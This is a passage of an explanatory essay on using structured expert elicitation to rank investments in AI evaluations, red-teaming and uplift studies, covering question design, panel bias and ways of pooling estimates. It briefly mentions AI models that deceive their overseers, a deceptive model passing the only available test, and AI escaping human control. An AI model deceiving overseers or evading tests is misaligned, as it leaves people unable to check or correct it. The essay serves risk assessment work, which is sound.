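# Using structured expert elicitation to prioritise AI evaluation and red-teaming investments

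## Why use expert probabilities to decide which AI tests to fund?

Structured expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities or quantities through a documented procedure designed to limit bias and let outsiders review the result. Engineers and regulators use it when they must make a decision but lack the data to calculate an answer. It could also help in choosing which AI tests to fund.

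AI companies, government institutes and charitable funders pay for tests of whether AI systems can do dangerous things, but none of them can pay for every test. Suppose a funder can afford one large project next year and has three proposals. A team of hackers would spend the year testing whether new models help with cyberattacks. A group of biologists would run an experiment on whether novices do laboratory work better with an AI model than without one. Computer scientists would build tests for whether a model deceives the people overseeing it. The proposals concern different harms and their results would come in different units, so the funder needs a common scale. It could use the probability and size of each harm, but nobody has measured them.

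### What the money buys

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The cheapest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing systems. Cybench, for example, is a set of security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Once someone has written the tasks, testing another model costs little.

Red-teaming is a controlled search, by people or software, for harmful behaviour or weaknesses in an AI system. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI testers still have no agreed scope or criteria for red-teaming, and that they concentrate on the model while neglecting the products and organisations around it. A funder may therefore get quite different work from two proposals that both promise red-teaming.

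Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of success at a task that comes from access to an AI system, and an uplift study is an experiment that compares people's performance with and without it. If 30 of 100 novices finish a task using the ordinary internet and 45 of 100 finish it with an AI model added, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. (The word presupposes an improvement, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary label.)

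*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) compares these kinds of evidence, along with reports of real incidents, by cost and useful life. The table adds a column for how close each is to actual harm.

| Evidence | Cost | Use for later models | Closeness to real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Low | Good, until the best models approach the maximum score | Distant: a system works alone on set tasks |
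| Red-teaming | High | Poor: findings belong to one model | Closer: people actively seek harmful behaviour |
| Uplift study | High | Poor: findings belong to one model | Closest of the tests: people attempt part of a harmful task, or a safe substitute |
| Incident report | Little to collect, but few exist | Limited: the models involved are older | Records real harm, though AI's share is often unclear |

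Even the uplift study does not measure the harm itself, because volunteers are not terrorists and researchers cannot ethically let them complete the task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists other difficulties specific to malicious tasks, including that the correct answer is often secret. It also notes that safety evaluations rarely measure how much a model adds to what people could already do with conventional tools.

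### Why data are scarce

The worst harms in question have not happened, so we cannot estimate their probability from past frequencies. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years does set an upper bound on the risk, but such a bound can be loose. If a hypothetical kind of attack had a 9.5% chance of occurring each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record also comes from a period when attackers had no capable AI to help them.

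Lesser harms do occur, chiefly in cybercrime, but the records rarely isolate AI's contribution. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role even where other sources confirm it, and that estimates of damage differ widely between sources. Researchers are also losing the comparison group of attacks made without AI, which they need to measure what AI adds, because attackers are adopting AI in ways that outsiders cannot see. Jackson and colleagues suggest that uplift studies with recruited participants may eventually be the only source of a baseline.

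Those studies are small and age quickly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the ones on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A 2024 trial with 15 red-team cells found no significant uplift. OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 experts and 50 students using GPT-4, found at most a mild effect. Anthropic's 2025 trial with eight people in a real laboratory found no evidence of uplift, but a 2026 study of 57 novices working only on computers reported that AI access multiplied their accuracy by 4.16. The tasks, participants and models all differ, so these results can't establish a trend, and every model named in the collection already has a successor.

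In a study of eight people, chance alone can produce a large gap between groups. Suppose researchers split eight volunteers evenly, and three of the four with AI succeed, compared with one of the four without. If four of the eight were going to succeed regardless, 17 of the 70 possible ways of picking the AI group would put at least three of those four in it, so a gap at least this large in AI's favour would appear by chance about 24% of the time. A null result from such a study is just as hard to interpret.

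### Probabilities as degrees of belief

When frequencies are missing, a probability can still express how strongly a person believes something, which is called subjective probability. A virologist who gives 20% to the claim that a novice could complete a certain procedure with a certain model should be equally willing to take either side of a bet at four to one against it. A colleague could give the same claim 60% without making a logical error. Goossens and Cooke, two risk analysts at Delft, write in *Expert judgement* that no rational mechanism exists for persuading people to adopt the same degrees of belief.

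Some people's probabilities match events better than others'. How well they match is called calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if rain falls on about 80 of the 100 days to which she gave an 80% chance of rain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, cites American rain forecasts as an example of good calibration and doctors' diagnoses of pneumonia as an example of very poor calibration. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, which probably helps. Specialists in AI catastrophe get no such feedback, and this is the most serious worry about using their probabilities.

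A single figure also doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Experts can therefore give a credible interval, a range they believe contains the true value with a given probability. For example, an expert who is 90% sure that between 5% and 40% of novices would succeed has given a 90% credible interval.

Some of the uncertainty behind such a range is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more evidence could reduce it. The rest, called aleatory uncertainty, is due to chance. For example, someone might give a 50% probability of heads to both a newly minted coin and one from a magician's pocket, but a hundred tosses would teach her a lot about the magician's coin and almost nothing about the new one. Paying for a test makes sense only where the uncertainty is epistemic.

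Murray and colleagues argue for using numbers because a verbal forecast is very hard to prove wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will raise damage "significantly", but if analysts predict a tenfold rise and the yearly totals do not change, a reviewer knows that something in the analysis has failed. Writing down probabilities also lets other people object to the view that a funder already acts on when picking the biology study over the cyber team.

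The opposite position is that a number lends false authority to a guess. Goossens and Cooke say elicitation suits quantities that nobody can measure in practice but on which theories and other measurements give some evidence. Their example is the toxicity of a substance for humans, which experiments on other species can help estimate. They exclude the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, and the existence of God, because nobody has the relevant expertise. AI-assisted cybercrime seems to qualify, since there are incidents, benchmarks and professionals who study attacks. It is much less clear whether an AI system escaping human control qualifies.

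### Where formal elicitation came from

Nuclear engineers argued decades ago about whether to use expert probabilities. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that in 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a frightening estimate of what the worst reactor accident could do, without a realistic estimate of its likelihood. Some of the experts consulted had refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that anyone could know it. In the 1960s a contractor supplied estimates of between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ accidents a year. The lower figure implies an average wait of roughly 700,000 times the age of the universe for one accident, and the Commission sensibly did not rely on it.

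In 1972 the Commission started again with Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team of more than 50 people used fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and assigned a probability to each failure. Their Reactor Safety Study came out in 1975. According to Goossens and Cooke, it was the first study to use expert judgement extensively, drawing on it for figures that the data could not supply. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on later nuclear work, explains that experts were needed because some of the phenomena were too rare or too severe for experiments or observation to resolve the questions about them.

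A review committee under the physicist Hal Lewis reported in 1978 that the study's methods were valuable, but that it had understated its uncertainties by a good deal and its executive summary claimed far too much. In January 1979 the NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that the study had identified as more important than people had thought. So the study had identified a neglected danger even though its totals were overconfident. That is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants a ranking, though it is only one episode, and Bartel draws on a lecture by a member of the Lewis committee.

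According to Goossens and Cooke, the next big reactor study (NUREG-1150, finished in 1990) was the first to attempt a structured procedure for the whole elicitation. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* reports that the procedure was a response to criticism of earlier work and made possible the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study had lacked. Nuclear analysts have since used elicitation to assess earthquake hazards, the frequency of coolant-loss accidents and the chance of a volcanic event at a waste repository.

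The NRC now advises its staff to consider elicitation when there is a decision to make, when information is sparse or uncertain, and when the benefit justifies the cost. It adds that anyone who can collect data should do that instead. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan likewise warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to the science. Past elicitation studies at Delft took between one person-month and one person-year of work.

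The warning applies in an unusual way to a funder of AI tests, because the money will pay for data collection whatever happens, and the experts only help choose which data to collect. But experts still struggle to give informed judgements without prior data to calibrate on, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Their estimates are therefore likely to be weakest for the harms about which least is known, and those may be the harms that most need testing.

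### Large risks, uncertain risks and useful tests

A test is worth funding if its result could change what someone does. Choosing tests for the risk that looks biggest, or the one experts are least sure about, doesn't select for this. The invented figures below, for a laboratory deciding on safeguards for a new model, show how much these approaches can differ in the tests they favour.

| Testing programme | Expected yearly harm | 90% credible interval | Effect of the result on the laboratory |
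|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber red-teaming | $400m | $300m–$500m | None: it will restrict cyber assistance whatever the team finds |
| Biology uplift study | $100m | $5m–$350m | It will add costly access controls if the estimate rises above $200m |
| Deception tests | $80m | $0–$600m | None: a deceptive model could pass the only test on offer |

On these figures, the biology study is the only one of the three worth buying, although cyber has the largest expected harm and deception has the widest interval. Only the biology study could change what the laboratory does. This conclusion would be different if the deception test were better or if the laboratory were still undecided about its cyber restrictions. Goossens and Cooke apply the same criterion to uncertainty analysis in general, which they consider warranted when, among other things, the choice between courses of action might change from one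 plausible scenario to another.

Murray and colleagues say that this kind of analysis can direct evaluation to the largest sources of uncertainty and to the places where further tests would have the greatest impact. These can differ, as the deception row shows. Jackson and colleagues judge that existing methods of AI risk assessment cannot yet support decisions about how to prioritise evaluation resources.

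It is also unclear how often AI tests affect decisions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that regulators and designers do not currently use uplift studies for go/no-go decisions, and that researchers should therefore describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than run formal hypothesis tests. However, the leading companies' published safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so at least some test results have definite consequences. A funder would have to ask, for each proposal, who will act on the result and how.

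To turn expert opinion into a ranking of tests, analysts first choose a few concrete scenarios and write a risk model for each. The model lists the steps from an AI capability to harm, each with a probability or quantity to be estimated. Experts estimate these values privately, discuss them and revise them, for example under the two-round IDEA protocol. The analysts then combine the answers using a mathematical rule that preserves the uncertainty. Next, they link the estimates to evidence by asking how the probability of a step would change if an AI model could solve a given benchmark task, and by updating the estimates as test results and incidents arrive. A computer simulation carries the uncertainty through all the steps to produce a range for the total harm. The six-step method of Murray and colleagues ends there. To rank testing programmes, someone must also list the results each programme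 might produce, work out which decisions those results would change, and compare the expected improvement, known as the value of information, with the programme's price.

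## How is a structured elicitation carried out?

### Writing questions with one meaning

The organisers start by writing down who will make the decision, when, between which options, and what answer would change it. Suppose a funder is considering a year of cyber red-teaming. The laboratory that would receive the results has promised to restrict its model's help with hacking if AI raises attackers' success rate by more than ten percentage points. The experts then need to estimate how much AI raises that rate.

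"Will the model help hackers?" is too vague a question to put to experts, though it is a natural first draft. Two experts who agree about everything to do with AI could still answer 1% and 95%, because one pictures a teenager attacking a bank and the other pictures a military intelligence unit attacking a dentist's office. The organisers have to settle at least six things before the estimates are meaningful.

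| Left open | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|
| Actor | Three criminals, each with two years' experience of breaking into networks, who know of no unpublished software flaws |
| Target | A hospital with 500 to 2,000 staff |
| Access | One named model, through its public interface with the normal safeguards, and up to $5,000 of use |
| Defences | Two-step login for remote staff, security updates within 30 days, nobody watching the network at night |
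| Period | 30 days from the first attempt |
| Success | Staff lose access to patient records for at least 24 hours |

The question becomes how many of 100 such groups would succeed if each attacked a different hospital of this kind. The experts then answer it again for groups with the ordinary internet and the usual hacking tools but no AI model. If an expert says 12 and 7, her estimate of the uplift is five percentage points, which is below the laboratory's limit.

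Murray and colleagues recommend taking the categories of attacker, target and method from established classifications, so that others can repeat the work. Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), cites a five-level scale of attackers, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber capabilities (OC5).

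Careful drafting does not catch every problem with a question. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, which seems to have widened the spread of answers. On another question, about the density of a coral-eating starfish, one participant cut an estimate from 60 to 0.6 on a second look (the true figure was 0.14). The researchers never scored the question on stranded turtles because the counting method changed during the study. People who run AI benchmarks and incident databases also change their methods, so a question should specify its data source and what happens if that source changes.

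The hospital question has a clear meaning, but its answer can't be checked because nobody will observe 100 matched gangs attacking 100 hospitals. It helps to add a related question whose answer can be checked, such as how many of 20 professional testers will break into a simulated hospital network next spring.

A risk model can contain dozens of uncertain quantities, too many for a full elicitation of each. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published guidance in 2014 on choosing which to elicit in full, and the statistician O'Hagan (2019) describes the method in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. The organisers make a quick best estimate of every quantity, with a rough range, and then vary one quantity at a time across its range to see how much the result changes. Suppose they estimate 200 attacks a year (150 to 250), a 5% success rate (2% to 8%) and a loss of $1m per success ($0.9m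 to $1.1m). The expected loss is $10m a year. It ranges from $7.5m to $12.5m as the number of attacks varies, from $9m to $11m as the loss per success varies, and from $4m to $16m as the success rate varies. The experts should therefore spend their time on the success rate, which affects the result most.

### Choosing the panel

O'Hagan advises four to eight experts for a SHELF workshop, and the reef study points to a similar size for IDEA. In that study, Hemming and colleagues randomly divided participants into eight groups, which ended up with five to nine members each. Most groups predicted at least as well as the typical participant, and pooling the predictions of all 58 people who finished did no better than the average small group. However, 18 of the original 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy, so Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting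 10 to 12 people per group.

More surprisingly, they found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise had any clear relation to accuracy, even on questions from the participants' own subject. Colleagues recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the typical man's 80% intervals contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the typical woman, whose intervals were somewhat wider. Colleagues had not recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants.

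I would not stretch this too far. 

The reef questions were about things that agencies measure every year, so a diligent outsider could look up past figures. There is much less to look up about attacks on hospitals, so experience may matter more. A sensible panel for that question might include a penetration tester, someone who has restored hospital systems after a ransomware attack, a researcher who tests AI models and a criminologist who studies how gangs choose victims.

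Organisers can find experts by asking those already recruited to suggest others. This is quick, but it may produce a panel of people who know and agree with each other. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, an IDEA exercise on AI and human performance enhancement, recruited its 33 participants from eight countries partly in this way. For SHELF, where the panel must settle on a joint answer, O'Hagan adds that members should listen to one another and that none should naturally defer to another.

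### Experts who favour their own field

A cyber red-teamer may overestimate the danger of cyberattacks because her employer hopes to win the red-teaming contract. She may also do so in good faith, since she probably chose the field because she thought it important, and she spends her weeks watching models misbehave in ways that a biologist never sees. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on healthcare decisions, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) use the term "motivational biases" for distortions that come from a stake in the outcome, and they warn that these can operate without any formal conflict of interest. Nobody seems to have measured how strong these biases are among people who test AI systems.

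Organisers can begin by asking panel members to disclose conflicts of interest. The standard SHELF form has a space for these next to the list of participants. For a funding decision, members should disclose whether their employer might bid for any of the programmes, whether they hold shares in AI companies, and which positions they have defended in public. Someone who stands to receive the money can submit written evidence without giving estimates. O'Hagan suggests a similar arrangement for eminent experts whose opinions are too fixed for a group discussion.

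Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who know the subject, so organisers also need ways to limit the influence of those interests. One way is to ask about facts. An expert who must estimate how many of 100 attacks would succeed has less room to promote her field than one who must rate the importance of cyber red-teaming, though she can still skew her estimate. It also helps to separate roles. Specialists often help to draft the questions, and *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* recommends defining roles clearly when the same people do several jobs. Ideally, whoever drafts the question on hospital attacks doesn't answer it.

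Finally, the analysts can calculate the result with and without the interested experts. Suppose six people estimate a success rate, and the two who work for red-teaming firms say 60% and 50% while the others say 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The average is 30% with all six and 17.5% without those two. The gap doesn't prove bias, since the red-teamers may know more. But if the choice of programme depends on which average the funder uses, the funder should hear the red-teamers' reasons before spending anything.

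### The evidence file, training and a trial run

People judge an event more probable when they can easily recall examples of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A widely reported AI-assisted break-in may therefore influence a panel more than three studies that found no effect. To counter this, SHELF uses an evidence dossier. The organisers collect the most relevant evidence in one document, the experts read a draft and add what is missing, and everyone goes through the final version before estimating. For the hospital question, the dossier would include benchmark scores, uplift studies (including null results), incident reports and the date of every model involved.

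O'Hagan bases the case for the dossier on the psychology of memory, not on a trial of dossiers. A dossier also carries a risk, because any figure in it may pull the experts' estimates towards that figure. Hemming and colleagues gave background data only where they were public and necessary to make a question clear. For AI, where evidence is scattered and much of it is out of date, a shared dossier seems worth that risk, provided that it doesn't open with one dramatic number.

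Experts who know their subject may never have expressed a judgement as a probability. EFSA's first attempt at a Delphi exercise with probabilities failed for this reason. The experts received detailed instructions by email, but their answers showed that they either had not read them or had not understood them. In a SHELF workshop that O'Hagan ran for a British health project in 2014, training, a practice question and a review of the evidence took the whole morning. Remote exercises can use less preparation. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, the organisers held a one-hour online meeting, then emailed a recording, written instructions and a spreadsheet. Practice questions with known answers can also serve as seed questions for scoring the experts.

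Someone who knows the subject but will not be on the panel should try the questions before the panel sees them. A trial run is the easiest way to find terms, such as "success", that could be read in two ways.

### Private estimates under the IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming and Burgman (2018) write in *Who to Trust?* that the protocol began as a way to improve the Australian government's biosecurity decisions and later spread to intelligence research, river management and defence procurement. Murray and colleagues adopted it for AI risk, including in a pilot based on the Cybench puzzles.

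Each expert first investigates the question alone and asks the facilitator about anything unclear. The expert then privately answers four questions, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible number of successful attacks out of 100?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

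Say an expert answers 5, 20, 8 and 60%. Her colleagues will have chosen other levels of confidence, so the analysts stretch or shrink every range to a common level, often 80%, before comparing them. They move each bound away from the best guess in proportion to the change in confidence:

- New lower bound: 8 − (8 − 5) × 80/60 = 4
- New upper bound: 8 + (20 − 8) × 80/60 = 24

If a bound is impossible, such as a negative number of attacks, they move it to the nearest possible value. The adjustment is rough, and the expert can overrule it in the second round if 4 to 24 doesn't match what she believes.

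The four answers do not give a full probability distribution. The protocol does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the single most likely value, or how the remaining 20% is split between values below the lowest estimate and values above the highest. Organisers who plan to use the answers in a risk model should specify both in the instructions. For the probability of a one-off event, users of IDEA commonly ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates. Phrasing the hospital question as a count out of 100 lets organisers keep the fourth question, which asks how confident the expert is in the range.

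The fourth question is meant to reduce overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. In some experiments, only about 65% of the ranges that people were 95% sure of contained the truth. Measurement scientists have the same problem. Slides published by the National Academies show that the reported confidence intervals for one physical constant missed today's best value for more than two decades.

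Part of the difficulty is that people do not distinguish well between high levels of confidence. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course how long to allow for a drive to Heathrow airport. Some had to give a time they were 95% sure of and others a time they were "almost sure" of, and both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they had to state their own level of confidence. That is direct evidence for the four-part question, but the question does not eliminate overconfidence. In the first round of the reef study, the typical participant's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time.

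Asking for the extremes before the best guess is also meant to limit anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls later estimates towards it. O'Hagan tested for anchoring with about 180 course participants, who had to judge how many Muslims the 2011 census counted in England and Wales. Half first gave the probability that the number exceeded 8 million, and half first gave the probability that it exceeded 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million figure first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both statements. Asking experts "Will AI cause more than $10bn of damage?" would introduce an anchor in the same way. Under IDEA and SHELF, the experts supply the first numbers themselves, and O'Hagan expects the low and high extremes to pull the best guess in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. This is plausible, but his experiment did not test it.

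### Discussion and revised estimates

The facilitator next shows the group a chart of everyone's estimates, without names. The experts compare reasons, look for evidence that others have missed and check that they all understood the question the same way. They don't have to agree. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the analysts combine these mathematically.

Private answers protect against group pressure. Juniors defer to seniors, and forceful speakers dominate. A group that wants to agree may also drop awkward arguments and become overconfident, which psychologists call groupthink. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average, so deferring to whoever sounds most certain is a poor strategy.

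In the reef study, 36 of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess after discussion became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value on 10 of the 13 scored questions after discussion, up from 9 before. Participants showed little sign of giving in to the group. If anything, they stuck to their first answers, and the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses. The study had no comparison group that revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come simply from thinking again. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, also compared estimates from before and after a workshop and found that the experts became less certain. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow, which is usually a reasonable assumption.

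Someone records the experts' reasons throughout the elicitation. In O'Hagan's health workshop, the group gave a probability of 0.2 that a certain rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately given a probability below 0.25. The facilitator questioned the figure and the group had reasons for keeping it, but nobody recorded them, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible. Written reasons are especially useful for AI because they help reviewers see when an estimate is out of date. If an expert's low estimate rested on models failing at long tasks, a reviewer a year later can see that it needs revising if models now succeed at them. SHELF records list the participants but not who made which argument, so that people can speak freely. For cyber or biological questions, the organisers may also need a restricted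 version of the record, since a good explanation of how an attack would succeed could help someone carry it out.

### How Delphi and SHELF differ

The Delphi method, which IDEA developed from, uses repeated anonymous questionnaires. After each round the experts see a summary of the group's answers and may change their own, but they don't debate directly. In the classic version they continue until they reach consensus, which studies have defined as from 51% to 80% agreement. EFSA's version collects probability distributions, stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the final answers with a formula.

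SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, also begins with private estimates. Each expert gives a plausible range, then a median, then the quartiles, which divide the range into four parts that the expert considers equally likely. O'Hagan prefers quartiles to 95% ranges because of results like those from the airport question. After a facilitated discussion, the group has to produce one distribution. Its members try to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their estimates and hearing their arguments, rather than on a belief they all share. The analysts then fit a curve to the answer. O'Hagan reports that none of his groups has ever failed to agree on this basis. That could mean the method works well, or that people readily compromise when a facilitator expects an answer.

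| | IDEA | Delphi (EFSA version) | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private | Private | Private |
| Contact between experts | Open discussion by email, call or meeting | Anonymous summaries only | Open discussion, preferably face to face |
| Final answer | Private estimates, combined by formula | Private estimates, combined by formula | One distribution agreed by the group |
| Main weakness | Discussion may still sway people | Misunderstandings are harder to spot | The wish to agree may hide real uncertainty |

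Nobody knows which protocol is most accurate. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning many real experts to different protocols and asking them questions whose answers later become known. O'Hagan says that researchers have regarded such an experiment as impractical. Soares and colleagues also find little or no evidence for choosing between the methods, so they match the method to the circumstances instead.

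Their suggestions conflict for a funder of AI tests, who has little evidence and also wants to commission research. They lean towards group agreement when evidence is scarce, because experts can learn from one another. But they advise against it when the purpose is to commission research, because it may hide disagreement between experts, and they favour procedures without discussion instead. IDEA looks like a reasonable compromise, since the experts can share what they know without having to agree, and the remaining disagreement may point to a test worth funding. Keeping the first-round estimates as well takes no extra work and shows how much of the disagreement was only confusion about the question.

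### Time and cost

O'Hagan's workshop took five experts a day and produced three distributions. At that pace, a risk model with 30 uncertain quantities would take ten days, more than most specialists will give. This is one reason to do the preliminary sorting that EFSA recommends. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks but asked their panel of nine human experts about only one. They experimented with using language models to produce estimates on a larger scale.

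Running an elicitation remotely spreads the work over several weeks. The reef study took five weeks from the opening conference call: two weeks for first estimates, a few days to prepare feedback, ten days of discussion by email and several days for revisions. It required nothing more elaborate than email, PDF forms and standard statistics, and Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace most of it. Neither timetable includes the weeks spent drafting questions and recruiting participants. The reef researchers sent 305 personal invitations, and 58 people completed both rounds.

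Published accounts tend to report time rather than money, so this budget uses assumed rates. Ten experts each spend a total of ten hours on the briefing, about 15 questions, the discussion and the revisions, which costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. An analyst works for 40 days at $600 a day ($24,000), and a facilitator works for ten days at $1,000 a day ($10,000). The total is $49,000, and the 50 days of staff time are towards the lower end of the range reported from Delft. A funder choosing between programmes that cost $1m each would spend about 5% of the cost of one programme on the elicitation. For a $60,000 benchmark, it would make more sense to ask two or three people for quick ranges, or just to build the benchmark.

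## How are the experts' answers combined, and who gets more weight?

After the second round, the analysts may have ten different answers to one question, but the risk model accepts only one. Statisticians use the term "pooling" for combining such answers with a mathematical rule.

### Averaging single probabilities

Suppose two experts estimate the probability that a criminal group using a certain AI model will get past a hospital's login system. One says 2% and the other says 38%. The simplest way to combine their estimates is to take the arithmetic mean, which gives (2% + 38%)/2 = 20%.

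Another rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The analysts turn each answer into odds, multiply the odds together, take the square root (or the nth root for n experts) and turn the result back into a probability:

- 2% becomes 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204
- 38% becomes 0.38/0.62 = 0.613
- √(0.0204 × 0.613) = 0.112
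- 0.112/1.112 = 10%

If one expert puts the probability of a successful attack at 2% and another puts it at 38%, averaging the probabilities gives 20%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 10%. The experts' odds differ by a factor of 30, and the odds at 10% differ from each expert's by a factor of about 5.5. A funder who multiplies the probability by the damage from a successful attack would see the estimated risk halve on switching from the first formula to the second.

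The median is the middle answer, or the arithmetic mean of the middle two if the number of answers is even. It can differ from the arithmetic mean of all the answers only when there are at least three experts.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 38% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2%, 5%, 38% | 15% | 5% | 8% |
| 2%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 38% | 14% | 5% | 1.5% |

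A very high answer greatly raises the arithmetic mean, and a very low one greatly lowers the geometric mean of odds. If anyone answers 0%, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say, so analysts who use it need to ban zeros or replace them with a small positive number. A single very high or very low answer doesn't move the median. This is useful when a panel member may be exaggerating to win a contract, but a drawback when the outlier is the only person who has seen the relevant attack.

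The choice of rule should depend partly on what evidence the experts share. The arithmetic mean is reasonable when experts hold rival accounts of how the world works and nobody knows whose is right. If one account gives a 2% probability of a break-in, the other gives 38%, and each is equally likely to be correct, the combined probability is ½ × 2% + ½ × 38% = 20%.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when the experts have seen the same evidence and read it differently. It also gives the same answer whether the analysts pool before or after new evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. For example, if a benchmark result triples everyone's odds, the two experts move to about 6% and 65%. The geometric mean gives 25% whether the analysts pool before or after the result. The arithmetic mean gives 35% if they pool afterwards, but 43% if they pool first and then triple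 the odds.

No kind of average gives the right answer when experts hold separate pieces of evidence that point in the same direction. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each moves to 20% after learning something the other doesn't know. Each discovery multiplies the odds by 2.25, so someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by 2.25 twice and arrive at 36%, while every average gives 20%. If both people had moved to 20% after reading the same incident report, 20% would be correct. Averaging is therefore safer after a discussion in which experts share what they know.

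Calculating a ranking of tests with both means takes little work. The choice of mean can also change how valuable a test seems, because the disagreement that pooling preserves is uncertainty that the test might remove.

### Averaging ranges

For most quantities in a risk model, the experts give ranges, which the analysts turn into probability distributions. The analysts can then average the distributions. For any given value, they take the mean of the experts' probabilities that the quantity falls below it. Quantile averaging is a shortcut that takes the mean of everyone's low values, the mean of everyone's high values, and so on. People who have just collected low and high estimates under IDEA will be tempted to use it.

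Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the ends of experts' ranges a common and rather severe mistake. In their example, one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and contains no value that either thought likely. Averaging the experts' probability distributions instead gives a range of about 0 to 11, which preserves their disagreement.

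The mistake shows up in real panels. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test on 33 panels whose experts had answered some questions with known answers. In 18 of the panels, the averaged ranges missed the truth so often, or so lopsidedly, that a standard statistical test rejected them at the 5% level.

Averaging experts' best guesses also works badly. Staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from using the median of the averaged distributions,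 and 1.65 times the error when they also gave better-performing experts more weight. They describe the 1.65 as a 65% reduction in error, but it is a 39% reduction. So even a funder who only wants one number per question should ask the experts for ranges.

### Weighting experts by their record

All these rules can give some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke, the Delft risk analyst, developed the best-known way to set the weights, which he calls the classical model. The experts answer the questions that matter and some seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

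The analysts then count how many true answers fell into each band. With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have half an answer in each outer band and four and a half in each inner one. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the departure from this pattern with the statistic

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where N is the number of seeds, sₖ is the share of true answers in band k and pₖ is the share there should be. An empty band adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by luck. Analysts read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for tests of this kind.

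Take an expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. Her 90% ranges missed six times in ten.

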